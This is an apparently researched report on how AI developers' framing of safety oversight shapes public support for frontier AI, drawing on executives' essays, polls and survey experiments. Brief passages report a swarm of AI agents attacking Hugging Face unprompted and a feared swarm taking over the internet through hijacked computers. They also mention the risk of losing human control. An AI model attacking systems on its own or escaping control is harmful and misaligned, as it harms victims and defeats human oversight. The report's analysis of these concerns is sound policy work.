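# How AI developers' framing of safety oversight affects public support for frontier AI development

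## What developers say about oversight, and what counts as public support

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. Executives at several of these companies tell the public that the technology could do great harm and that their companies should keep building it under safety oversight. Safety oversight covers testing, auditing, reporting and the power to delay or stop a system. Developers can oversee their own work, or an outside body or a government can oversee it, and it matters which one a speaker means.

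An AI company that says its technology is dangerous and that the company should be supervised while building it could make people more or less willing to let it continue. Some people might reason that a supervised danger is tolerable, as with aircraft. Others might hear the word "dangerous" and wonder why anybody is building the technology at all. Researchers call this a question about framing, which means presenting the same subject in a way that makes some considerations stand out over others.

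The question of how developers' framing of safety oversight affects public support probably has no single answer, because companies send several different messages about oversight, and pollsters and commentators use "public support" to mean at least six different things.

### Four messages

Developers can warn of danger without proposing any particular response. In a 38-page essay in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). By September, he could cite an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet with a network of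 hijacked computers. A listener could take this warning as a reason for almost any policy, including a ban, or could simply think better of Amodei for being candid.

When developers present their work as development under outside supervision, they also ask for someone other than the company to check the work and have power over it. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), written by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" that would apply to the handful of laboratories at the frontier and spare startups. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Amodei, makes a more detailed proposal modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control,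 and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model whose risks it judged unacceptable.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI systems from driving their own improvement unchecked. The proposal is strict, but it would still allow developers to keep building, and the essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

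A company's assurance that it supervises itself sounds similar but involves a much weaker commitment. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord declaring that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signers agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent external auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole arrangement. The external auditor takes this somewhat beyond pure self-supervision. But the accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and a company that dropped its auditor would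 face no legal penalty under it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the commitments should give people more confidence in the technology.

Another argument, from benefit or from competition with China, treats rules mainly as a burden. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety", and asked readers to imagine trying to win the Space Race with California's industries tangled in state-by-state regulation. OpenAI still accepted some rules. In the accompanying letter OpenAI (2025) recommended that California harmonise its requirements with those of other democracies, and noted that it intended to sign the European Union's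 code of practice for AI. The Space Race comparison implies a rival, which the Trump administration explicitly identifies as China. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) summarised the administration's position after the November midterm elections as being that companies should regulate themselves and race ahead lest China win. Concern about competition can also accompany support for strict rules. Amodei cites the danger of authoritarian states building AI first as a reason against a pause, but still asks for strict law.

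Developers' real statements seldom contain only one message. In one article, Lehane cites a colleague's call for "extreme caution", asks Congress for binding rules, promises that OpenAI will slow or stop any system it cannot safeguard, and argues that strong safeguards serve American leadership because people will not adopt a technology they distrust. If the article improved a reader's opinion of OpenAI, nobody could tell which message was responsible.

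### Six things that "public support" can mean

The loosest measure of public support is a person's attitude to AI in general. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews surveys from several countries, most of them from 2023. In August 2023, 52% of US adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 10% felt more excited than concerned. But in another survey that January, 46% of Americans expected AI to do equal amounts of harm and good. Neither figure shows what people wanted done about AI.

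Trust in AI companies is a separate matter, since a person can use a product every day and think poorly of the company that makes it. In July 2023, according to Dreksler and colleagues, 82% of US voters agreed that technology executives cannot be trusted to regulate their own industry. Amodei thinks this kind of distrust explains the public's gloom about AI, which his critics blame on his warnings. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reported his view that ordinary people have distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades, and would dismiss an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer. This explanation would clear Amodei of blame, and he offered it as a belief rather than a finding. Still, distrust of AI companies is distinct from worry about AI, since a message could raise trust in Anthropic without reducing worry, or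 reduce worry without raising trust.

Support for regulation was already high before the companies' recent appeals. Dreksler and colleagues cite an October 2022 survey in which 71% of people worldwide disagreed with the statement that AI regulation is not needed. In the US, support had risen from 57% to 66% in two years. This support does not imply trust in regulators, since 63% of Americans said in 2023 that government regulators lack an adequate understanding of emerging technologies.

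Support for development here mainly means willingness to let more capable AI be built. Pollsters usually approach it by asking about pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In late September 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right. A respondent who wants all frontier work to stop tomorrow would choose "too quickly", but presumably so would Amodei, who wants the work to continue at a slower pace.

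Acceptance of local data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, is an unreliable measure of opinion about AI itself, because residents may object to the electricity bills, the water use or the loss of land. Amodei regards hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. If he is right, a town that refuses a data centre is mostly expressing fear about jobs. That fear has little to do with whether someone should supervise frontier AI, and worry about bills has even less.

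Elected officials may act with or against public opinion. President Trump has resisted a slowdown, although 54% of Republicans told NORC that AI is moving too quickly. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, introduced a bill to halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards, but it has not become law. When Democrats won the midterms in November 2026, investors took the result as bad news for AI, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 9.3% in a day, NDTV reported. But people vote on many issues at once, and in the September poll 39% of adults said they trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Election results can affect frontier development, but they are a poor measure of what voters think about it.

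The same person can seem to support frontier AI development on one of these outcomes and oppose it on another. A respondent can, without contradiction, want a government agency to test every frontier model and block the ones that fail, and also want companies to keep building models that pass. She would be among the strictest respondents on a question about regulation, but would side with the industry's defenders on a question about banning frontier AI.

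The September poll suggests that some people hold views close to those of the imagined respondent. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 80% of adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting technological innovation. Those groups must overlap, so at least roughly 30% of adults held both views. The question about pace provides a stricter test. Some 35% did not think AI was moving too fast, so by the same arithmetic at least 15% of adults combined that opinion with a strong wish for human control. Both figures are minimums, and they only approximate the share of people who share the imagined respondent's views, since caring about human control is vaguer than favouring a power to block models.

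### How surveys measure opinion, and where a poll stops

For the September poll, NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel, which recruits members by random selection from the population. An opt-in panel instead consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small payments. Opt-in panels are cheap, and researchers weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. But weighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits that make people sign up.

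Labow gives the poll's margin of sampling error as plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. By convention, this means that chance in drawing the sample should move a result no further than that from the true figure in 19 samples out of 20. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives a certain answer, the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or 2.1 points for 2,140 people split evenly. Published margins are usually larger because weighting reduces precision. With a margin of 2.9 points, the majority for "too quickly" is secure, but the 23% who trust the Democrats more on AI and the 21% who trust the Republicans more are effectively tied. The margin accounts only for chance, not for slanted wording, and strictly speaking it has no basis in an opt-in panel, which is not a random sample.

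Question wording and format can affect survey results more than sampling does. Dreksler and colleagues warn that simple differences in terminology can produce vastly different responses. When a forced choice makes respondents pick between stated policies, the result also depends on which policies are listed. In July 2023, pollsters gave US voters arguments for international and for national regulation of AI, and 41% preferred international regulation while 24% preferred national. This result doesn't show how many of the same voters would have chosen to stop development if that had been an option. An October 2022 survey instead let people judge each possible regulator separately, and majorities worldwide approved of governments (67%), an independent AI regulator (67%), industry (64%) and a combination (70%).

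Even a flawless poll cannot show that a company's message caused an opinion. Amodei and Lehane published their appeals in the weeks before NORC's interviewers started work, but people were also hearing about the Hugging Face attack and about data centres in the midterm campaigns. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, a concern he could easily have formed without reading an executive's essay. The influence may also run the other way, since executives read polls and can adjust what they say to a public that is already worried. Tracking opinion over time does not fully solve the problem. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, but AI systems, news coverage and people's own experience of AI were all changing over the same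 period, and the trend does not show how much each contributed.

A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning what people read. Suppose a researcher recruits 2,000 people, gives half of them a statement in which a developer asks for government supervision and the other half a text on an unrelated subject, then asks everyone whether companies should go on building more capable AI. Because assignment is random, the two groups match on average in politics, occupation and prior reading, so a difference in their answers of more than about 4.4 points, the margin of error for comparing two groups of 1,000, can be attributed to the text. An experiment with smaller groups can easily miss a real effect of two or three points. Using an opt-in panel biases the results less than it would in a poll, because the researcher compares people within the same sample, although people who join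 panels may react to a text differently from people who don't. The experiment also measures only the response to a single reading, usually minutes afterward, without a critic's reply to the company.

A conjoint experiment varies several features of a policy at once. Respondents see two policy packages side by side and choose one, then repeat the exercise with new pairs. One package might combine testing by the developer, no government power to block a release, and lower electricity prices, while the other combines testing by a federal agency, a power to block, and slower progress than China's. A computer sets each feature at random, so researchers can estimate how much one feature, such as federal testing, adds to a package's chance of being chosen, averaged over the other features. This design suits AI policy because safety, cost and international rivalry are often at stake together. However,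 the packages are hypothetical, and choosing the better of two does not show that a respondent would accept either.

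## Why the message might build support, and why it might erode it

In August 2026 an investor accused Dario Amodei of turning Americans against AI by warning them about it. Amodei replied that people distrusted his industry for much older reasons. Between them, they raised many of the arguments about whether safety messages increase or reduce support for frontier AI.

### The exchange between Baker and Amodei

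Gavin Baker, chief investment officer of the investment firm Atreides Management, said on the *All-In* podcast that people he trusted had told him about a remark by Amodei that Anthropic might at some point be the only private company in the world. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic employee, called the story "completely false", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* Baker thanked him for the correction but added that serious people in Silicon Valley had believed the story because it fitted Amodei's public messaging.

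Baker's larger complaint was about that messaging. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Defends AI Regulation As Shield Against Corporate Monopolies*, he argued that warnings about AI add to pressure for regulation and for limits on data centres, and that those limits make it harder for AI to deliver its benefits. The Indian Express (2026) reported that Baker thought Amodei had already "lost the argument" over regulation and asked him to become "a more positive advocate for his own industry".

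Amodei answered on 15 August in a two-part post on X. He said he had not lost the argument, because the Trump administration was reportedly moving towards testing frontier models before release, which he supported. He also denied that his messaging was mostly negative, and said he had given risks and benefits about equal weight. According to Ma, he complained that social media clips make him sound gloomier than he is.

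Amodei blamed the public's negative view of AI on a decades-old distrust of companies and governments, which he called "a crisis of trust". He wrote that to win trust back, "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer" (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, 2026). He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they have failed to deliver on their big promises.

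David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-hosts *All-In* and was President Trump's AI adviser until May 2026, pointed out that Amodei had not personally denied the remark about the only private company. Fidji Simo, an adviser to OpenAI, said she disagreed with Amodei on most things but thought he was right about cancer. She added that a great deal of the infrastructure needed to turn smarter models into cures is missing. If she is right, Amodei's preferred remedy could take years, and companies will have to say something in the meantime. Amodei advised being honest about the risks, which he claimed is no worse for public trust than ignoring them and may be better.

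Baker's account holds only if the warnings reached the people who oppose data centres and changed their minds. *Why does everyone hate data centers?* (Silver, 2026) reports that about 70% of Americans oppose building data centres in their own communities, and that the backlash surprised Silicon Valley. Much of the criticism concerns electricity and water, which Amodei's warnings are not about. Mint's *AI data centres are ‘best thing’ for working-class Americans* reports that Baker has also named a different cause, alleging that the Chinese Communist Party is funding a campaign against data centres and spreading it through TikTok. The more of the opposition such a campaign explained, the less could be attributed to Amodei's essays.

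Amodei's account also has a gap, because decades-old distrust cannot by itself explain a recent surge. Silver found that Google searches for "data center" in 2026 were about 3.5 times their 2025 level and almost 10 times their 2024 level. Searches measure attention rather than hostility, but something new was evidently happening, which may have been construction, electricity bills, warnings or accidents. Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that a serious safety incident could provoke a public backlash, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

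Baker and Amodei could both be partly right. A warning might do little damage if people trust the company that gives it, but a lot if they already distrust that company.

### Why the message might build support

One argument for the message is that it should reassure the many people who object to frontier AI because they think it could hurt them. Supervision prevents some harm, so if a company persuades these people that an outside body will supervise its work, they should expect less harm and be more willing to let the work continue.

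Other industries operate comfortably under supervision. Kahn (2026) notes in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that San Francisco has food safety rules and more than 3,000 restaurants, and that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting vehicles. But restaurants don't ask for inspection by warning that their food could be deadly. The AI developers' message raises both perceived danger and trust in oversight, so its net effect on public support could be positive or negative.

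In a simple model, the harm a person expects from frontier AI is H(1 − E), where H is the danger she perceives and E is the share of it she believes oversight will prevent. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from a survey.

| Situation | H | E | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 10 | 0.2 | 8 |
| After it, if she largely believes in the oversight | 14 | 0.5 | 7 |
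| After it, if she mostly doubts the oversight | 14 | 0.3 | 9.8 |

The message raises H from 10 to 14 in both cases. Whether expected harm then rises or falls depends on how much she believes in the oversight. It falls only if 14(1 − E) is less than 8, which requires E to exceed about 0.43.

The effect also depends on what the listener feared beforehand. Suppose another person already put the danger at 14 and the effectiveness of oversight at 0.2, so that she expected harm of 11.2. She learns nothing new about the danger from the message. If it raises her estimate of oversight's effectiveness only to 0.3, her expected harm still falls to 9.8. Amodei's case for honesty depends on an audience like this, since he describes the risks as ones that people "instinctively understand are real". Baker seems to have in mind an audience that was fairly calm until Amodei spoke.

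Asking for supervision might even lower E. When Amodei calls for a law requiring outside tests, he is also telling listeners that no such law exists. Someone who had assumed a government agency already checked these systems would come away more worried about the danger and less confident in the oversight.

The model leaves out the benefits of AI, which Baker wants companies to talk about. It also treats a small chance of catastrophe as equivalent to a certain but modest loss. Some people would refuse any chance of catastrophe, and a lower average loss would not reassure them.

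The message might also build support by making the company more credible. People discount claims that benefit the person making them, but a company that calls its own product dangerous seems to be risking its sales. Listeners may conclude that the company is honest, and then also believe what it tells them about oversight.

Critics doubt that the warnings hurt the developers. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) suggests that a frightening account of a product may be the best advertising there is. One of its examples is a story from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document that companies voluntarily publish about a model's training, failures and safety breaches. OpenAI left out the prompts and interventions of the people involved, which made the model look more independent than it was.

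Anthropic's October 2026 share filing suggests that warnings do some political harm to the company that issues them. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, relaying a Politico report, lists consequences that the company said its public positions on AI safety might have, including investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that could affect its staff. But companies preparing to sell shares routinely disclose long lists of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They also have a legal reason to do so, because investors can sue over concealed risks. The filing is therefore better evidence that Anthropic foresees these consequences than that it has suffered them.

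A listener who wants firmer proof of sincerity could look for a larger sacrifice. Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but asks him to back a law that would hurt Anthropic. The law would require any company that offers a model to the public to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that others could run it. But a company cannot recall weights once it has published them, so someone who believed the model was dangerous might refuse for that reason, and a refusal would not show that Amodei was insincere. Delay is a clearer signal because it slows a company down whatever its motive. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face.

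A deeper problem with the argument from credibility is that it applies to the warning but not to the assurance. Warning that a product is dangerous may go against the company's interest, but assuring people that oversight will contain the danger clearly serves it. A listener who trusts claims that go against the speaker's interest and discounts those that serve it would believe the warning and doubt the assurance. In the model, her H would rise to 14 while her E stayed at 0.2, raising her expected harm from 8 to 11.2. Her support would fall because she believed the company's warning.

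Outside rules might instead make trust in the company unnecessary. People can deal with a business they distrust if someone else can inspect and punish it. Those who think AI companies are dishonest could accept frontier development if an independent body held power over the companies. Amodei's post offers an analogy with courts, which he wrote can feel stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people far better than mob justice does. He used it to argue that regulation can spread power, not to predict public opinion.

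However, people also need to trust the supervisor, and Amodei himself says ordinary people distrust governments as well as companies. He also supports a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. People might see such a body as independent experts or as the industry inspecting itself. Sacks called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval and a handicap against China. He also accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, which would give people another reason to distrust the rules.

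Outside rules can replace trust in developers only among people who trust the supervisor more than they trust the developers. It may matter a good deal whether the company's message names a federal agency, an industry body or an independent laboratory as the supervisor.

### Why the message might erode support

Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, thinks AI companies should keep the word "safety" out of their advertising, as airlines learned to do long ago. She argues that an assurance of safety makes people picture the danger and then associate that danger with whoever gave the assurance, so a company that keeps talking about safety makes its product and its whole industry seem unsafe. She takes the psychology from the linguist George Lakoff's point, in his 2004 book *Don't Think of an Elephant*, that anyone told not to think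 of an elephant has to picture one first.

Drawing partly on Richard Popp, a historian of airline advertising, Gioino reports that by the 1930s airlines were following unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work in their ads. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s, when it advertised its security during a wave of hijacking and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people. The aviation security expert Glen Winn says the disaster finally persuaded the industry to stop using the word "safe".

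Pan Am's experience is weak evidence for the claim about words, because passengers had a much stronger reason than the airline's wording to lose faith in it. But it does show how badly an assurance can fail. In the model, if a company raised E to 0.5 and then suffered a disaster, E might fall to 0.1. With H at 14, expected harm would then rise from 7 to 12.6, well above the 8 that people expected before the company said anything.

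Gioino applies the lesson to an Anthropic television advertisement called "There's hope in hard questions". It opened on a burning house, then showed facial recognition scanning a crowd, a person sleeping on a city street and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether people can trust AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had taken it for satire. Gioino believes that general audiences remembered the dystopia and forgot the company's claim to be grappling with it. This is plausible, but it is her interpretation, not a measurement of what viewers remembered.

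She concedes that warnings have worked on engineers, safety researchers, corporate buyers and investors, who take them as a sign of diligence. This fits the model, because people who already trust Anthropic would start with a higher E. It also weakens the argument from credibility, because a company sacrifices little by issuing a warning that attracts corporate customers.

In a November 2025 interview with CBS News, relayed by Digi24's *Șeful Anthropic compară riscurile AI cu cele ale industriei tutunului*, Amodei compared a silent AI industry to the makers of cigarettes and opioids, who knew of dangers and did not talk about them. Silence worked for the airlines because flying became very safe and regulators dealt with the danger out of passengers' sight. It eventually hurt the tobacco companies, since smoking kept killing people and the public found out what the companies had known. Whether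 silence would work for AI developers therefore depends mainly on whether they have the danger under control, not on how they word their message. The airline comparison is most persuasive to people who think the danger is small.

Sacks attacked the message from another direction. On 13 September 2026, Amodei told CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that "we need to slow down". Sacks gave his answer in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

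1. A company is responsible for making its product safe.
2. A company that cannot control its product should not build it.
3. Amodei talks as if he cannot control what Anthropic is building.
4. So Amodei should either explain how he will make it safe or step aside for someone who can.

Asianet Newsable quotes him as saying it makes no sense to run a frontier AI company while believing that frontier AI will "end humanity". This overstates Amodei's position, which is that the dangers are serious and that developers need time and outside checks to manage them. But a person could easily understand and accept the charge of inconsistency without knowing anything about AI.

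Sacks did not want development to stop. He told CBS News that the risks are manageable and that he wanted to "proceed safely", so his conclusion is about who should build frontier AI. But someone who agrees that nobody should build what they cannot control, and who thinks Anthropic is at least as careful as its rivals, could reasonably conclude that nobody should build frontier AI. In that case, the argument Sacks meant to calm people would increase support for a ban.

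Anthropic has given two answers. The original, which Vox described in 2023 in *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, is that safety research requires building advanced models, because nobody can study how such models deceive people without having one. The other is that somebody will build powerful AI anyway. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called humanity's passage through this period "inevitable". If that is true, a careful company that stops building it gives up its influence without reducing the danger.

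Sacks can't easily reject that premise, since he says China would race ahead if American companies paused. He and Amodei disagree about whether the danger comes from incompetent management or from the technology and the race to build it. Replacing Amodei might help if the danger comes from management, but if it comes from the race, his successor would face the same problem. A sceptical listener could reject both men's positions, because companies help make the outcome inevitable when they keep building on the grounds that others will.

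Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects that warnings of catastrophe promote AI by implying that it is very powerful. She told the BBC that the warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She also argues that they draw people's limited attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, which are happening now.

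Exaggeration of this kind might well increase support for development, at least among investors and people who are impressed by power, but it would erode support among those who come to see safety talk as a sales pitch. It could also leave people's actual complaints unanswered, because a developer could pass every outside test Amodei proposes while polluting a town's air or underpaying the people who label its data.

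Technology leaders reply that they are only warning people about an inevitable future and that safety is a top priority, according to the BBC passage in Information for Practice's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*. Amodei gave a more useful answer to the related charge of "safety theater". In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he said that some of his claims "just can be verified now" while others depend on the future. The Hugging Face attack, two months after Bender's remarks, supports him on cyberattacks because the victim was a real company. It does not show that AI could destroy humanity, and it has no bearing on whether the warnings distract people from other harms.

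### Which of these claims a researcher could test

Most of these arguments include a claim about how people react, and a survey experiment could test many of those claims. It would mainly need to measure perceived danger, belief in oversight and willingness to let AI be built separately. An experiment that measured only willingness could show no effect if the message raised both fear and reassurance and the two cancelled out.

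| Claim | Possible test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision reassures people | Give random groups a warning alone, the same warning with outside oversight, or an unrelated text | The text with oversight leaves people no more willing than the warning alone |
| Admitting danger makes a company credible | Attribute the same warning, and then the same assurance, to a developer or to a university | People believe the developer no more than the university, or believe only its warning |
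| Outside rules stand in for trust | Vary the supervisor, and compare people who trust AI companies with people who don't | Oversight reassures only those who already trust the companies |
| Talking about safety attaches danger to the speaker | Show a company's advertisement with or without safety language, and record what people remember | Perceived danger is the same in both groups |
| Warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms | Have people read about catastrophe, then rate their concern about jobs, pollution and bias | Concern about present harms does not fall |
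| Warnings fuel opposition to data centres | Have people read one of Amodei's warnings, then ask about a data centre near them | Opposition does not rise |

Sacks's principle is that a company should not build what it cannot control. Researchers could study how this principle affects public opinion by asking people who have heard it whether they want a different company to build frontier AI or want nobody to build it. A survey can't settle whether the principle is right, because that is a moral question.

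Amodei's claim that only real benefits will restore trust is harder to test, because researchers can't randomly assign benefits such as a cure for cancer. They could instead compare how people respond to a report of a medical result that AI has already helped produce and to a promise of future cures. Baker's claim is also hard to test, because he blames years of repeated warnings that reached people through news reports and short clips. An experiment that found no effect from a single essay would leave much of his claim untested.

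## Experiments on messages about AI's risks and benefits

In survey experiments, people who have just read about AI's dangers are less willing to see it developed, and those who have just read about its benefits are somewhat more willing. Only a few such experiments asked about development itself. The others measured outcomes such as concern, support for regulation or readiness to sign a petition, and their texts seldom dealt with who would supervise AI development.

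### Articles about benefits and articles about dangers

In the most relevant experiment, American researchers surveyed 3,165 people in May 2024 from an online panel that matched the US census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group then went straight to the questions. A second group first read a 426-word mock news article, which predicted better diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets through facial recognition, and lessons tailored to each pupil. A third group read a pessimistic 405-word article on the same subjects, which warned, for instance, that students might no longer learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

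All three groups then rated their support for further AI development on a scale from 1 to 7. The benefit article raised average support by 0.24 points and the danger article lowered it by 0.67. The danger article also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the benefit article did not lower it. These results fit Baker's complaint that warnings add to pressure for regulation and his fear that they turn people against the technology. The danger article's effect on support was about three times as large as its effect on views of regulation.

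The size of the effect on support is less certain than its direction. The researchers reported the same estimates, +0.24 and −0.67, for support and for a separate question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. The match may be a coincidence, or someone may have copied the wrong numbers.

The researchers also ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so it kept its impatient members and finished with 1,330 people, compared with 829 and 877 in the article groups. If impatient people think differently about AI, the comparison with the control group is slightly off. Comparing the two article groups with each other largely avoids this problem, and they differed by 0.91 points. However, everyone who remained in those groups had spent at least 30 seconds on the article, and many people spend less than that on a news story.

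Shorter messages seem to have less effect. Bingaman and colleagues (2021) showed people a single sentence with a picture. Support for developing AI was 58% in the control group, 59% among people who read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and 55% among those who read that it could end humanity. One sentence may be too little to change many minds, or people in 2021 may have thought the end of humanity too unlikely to worry about.

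Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested narrower messages on 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. The positive text described how AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The negative text warned that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. A control group read neither text.

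The table shows the main effects from both experiments, compared with the control group. The percentages express each effect as a share of the full scale, so readers can roughly compare effects measured on a 7-point scale with those measured on one from −100 to 100.

| Outcome | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| **News articles, 2024 (scale 1 to 7)** | | |
| AI will be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 (7%) | −0.80 (13%) |
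| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 (4%) | −0.67 (11%) |
| Importance of federal regulation | no significant fall | +0.21 (4%) |
| **Environmental texts, 2025 (scale −100 to 100)** | | |
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 (10%) | −29.4 (15%) |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (2%) | +5.4 (3%) |
| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 (8%) | −6.3 (3%) |
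| Expected future use of AI chatbots | −0.6 (under 1%) | −9.3 (5%) |

In both experiments, people's beliefs about AI moved more than their views on regulation. The environmental texts' effects on support for regulation are statistically fragile. Brodeur and colleagues report that their positive text lowered support for regulation, but the p-value was 0.069, above the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if the text had no effect. They also used one-sided tests, which count only evidence in the predicted direction. This was legitimate because they had registered their predictions in advance, but the more common two-sided test would roughly double the p-values, to 0.14 for the positive text and 0.054 for the negative one, and neither result would be significant.

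The negative texts had the larger effect on most outcomes, but this doesn't prove that bad news about AI is inherently more persuasive than good news. Neither team tried to match its texts for strength, and the positive texts could have been more exciting. The texts in the environmental experiment also covered different subjects, with the positive one about buildings and the negative one about AI in general, including ChatGPT. This could explain why the positive text had a large effect on heating subsidies and none on chatbot use.

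The electricity text also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, by 10.5 points. Baker links warnings about AI to hostility to data centres, but the effect may also run in the other direction, with complaints about electricity worsening people's view of AI as a whole.

Brodeur and colleagues didn't ask participants whether companies should go on developing AI, but they did vary the messenger, attributing each text either to a scientist's research or to a news article. Responses differed by messenger on only one of the many outcomes, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge, and one difference among so many could easily be chance. But the journalist was only relaying the scientist's findings, and neither stood to gain from being believed. Companies that describe the dangers of their own products are very different messengers, and this comparison provides little evidence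 about how people would respond to them.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of Bender's claim about distraction in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about existential risk (the risk that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster) became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about more immediate harms.

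This is fairly good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry about AI. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and legislatures, which have limited pages and hearings and might devote them to extinction rather than, say, labour conditions. Bender could accept the experiments and still object to how editors and politicians divide their time.

If worries about AI accumulate, a developer that warns of catastrophe can't expect to distract people from job losses or electricity bills, and may give them one more thing to worry about. However, the finding is about concern, and people can become more concerned about AI without wanting anyone to stop building it.

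### What makes people act

Campaigners want to know which messages lead people to act. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, wrote in a proposal on the funding site Manifund that few people who worry about AI join campaigns or pressure politicians. It planned to show people different possible harms, including job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk, and to measure both what they intended to do and what they did.

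A British trial in March 2026 randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored highest, at 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships scored 38, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index is relative, so the score of 14 probably does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. Some of the differences between harms may also be due to chance. If the trial kept the eight groups originally planned, each had about 430 people, and petition-signing rates in two groups would have to differ by about 6 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

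The low score for the extinction message suggests that a chief executive's talk of catastrophe won't lead many people to campaign for regulation. But the trial didn't measure support for AI development, which could respond differently. Someone might become convinced that AI could kill everybody and want all frontier work to stop, yet think a petition would be useless. She would score low on willingness to act and even lower on support for development.

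The trial also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and that people were more likely to act on harms that are happening now and affect others they feel responsible for. The second finding fits an experiment by Choi (2023), in which describing AI's effects as near rather than distant raised perceived risks but not perceived benefits. It may also help explain why messages about extinction did badly, since extinction is usually described without a date or a particular person at risk.

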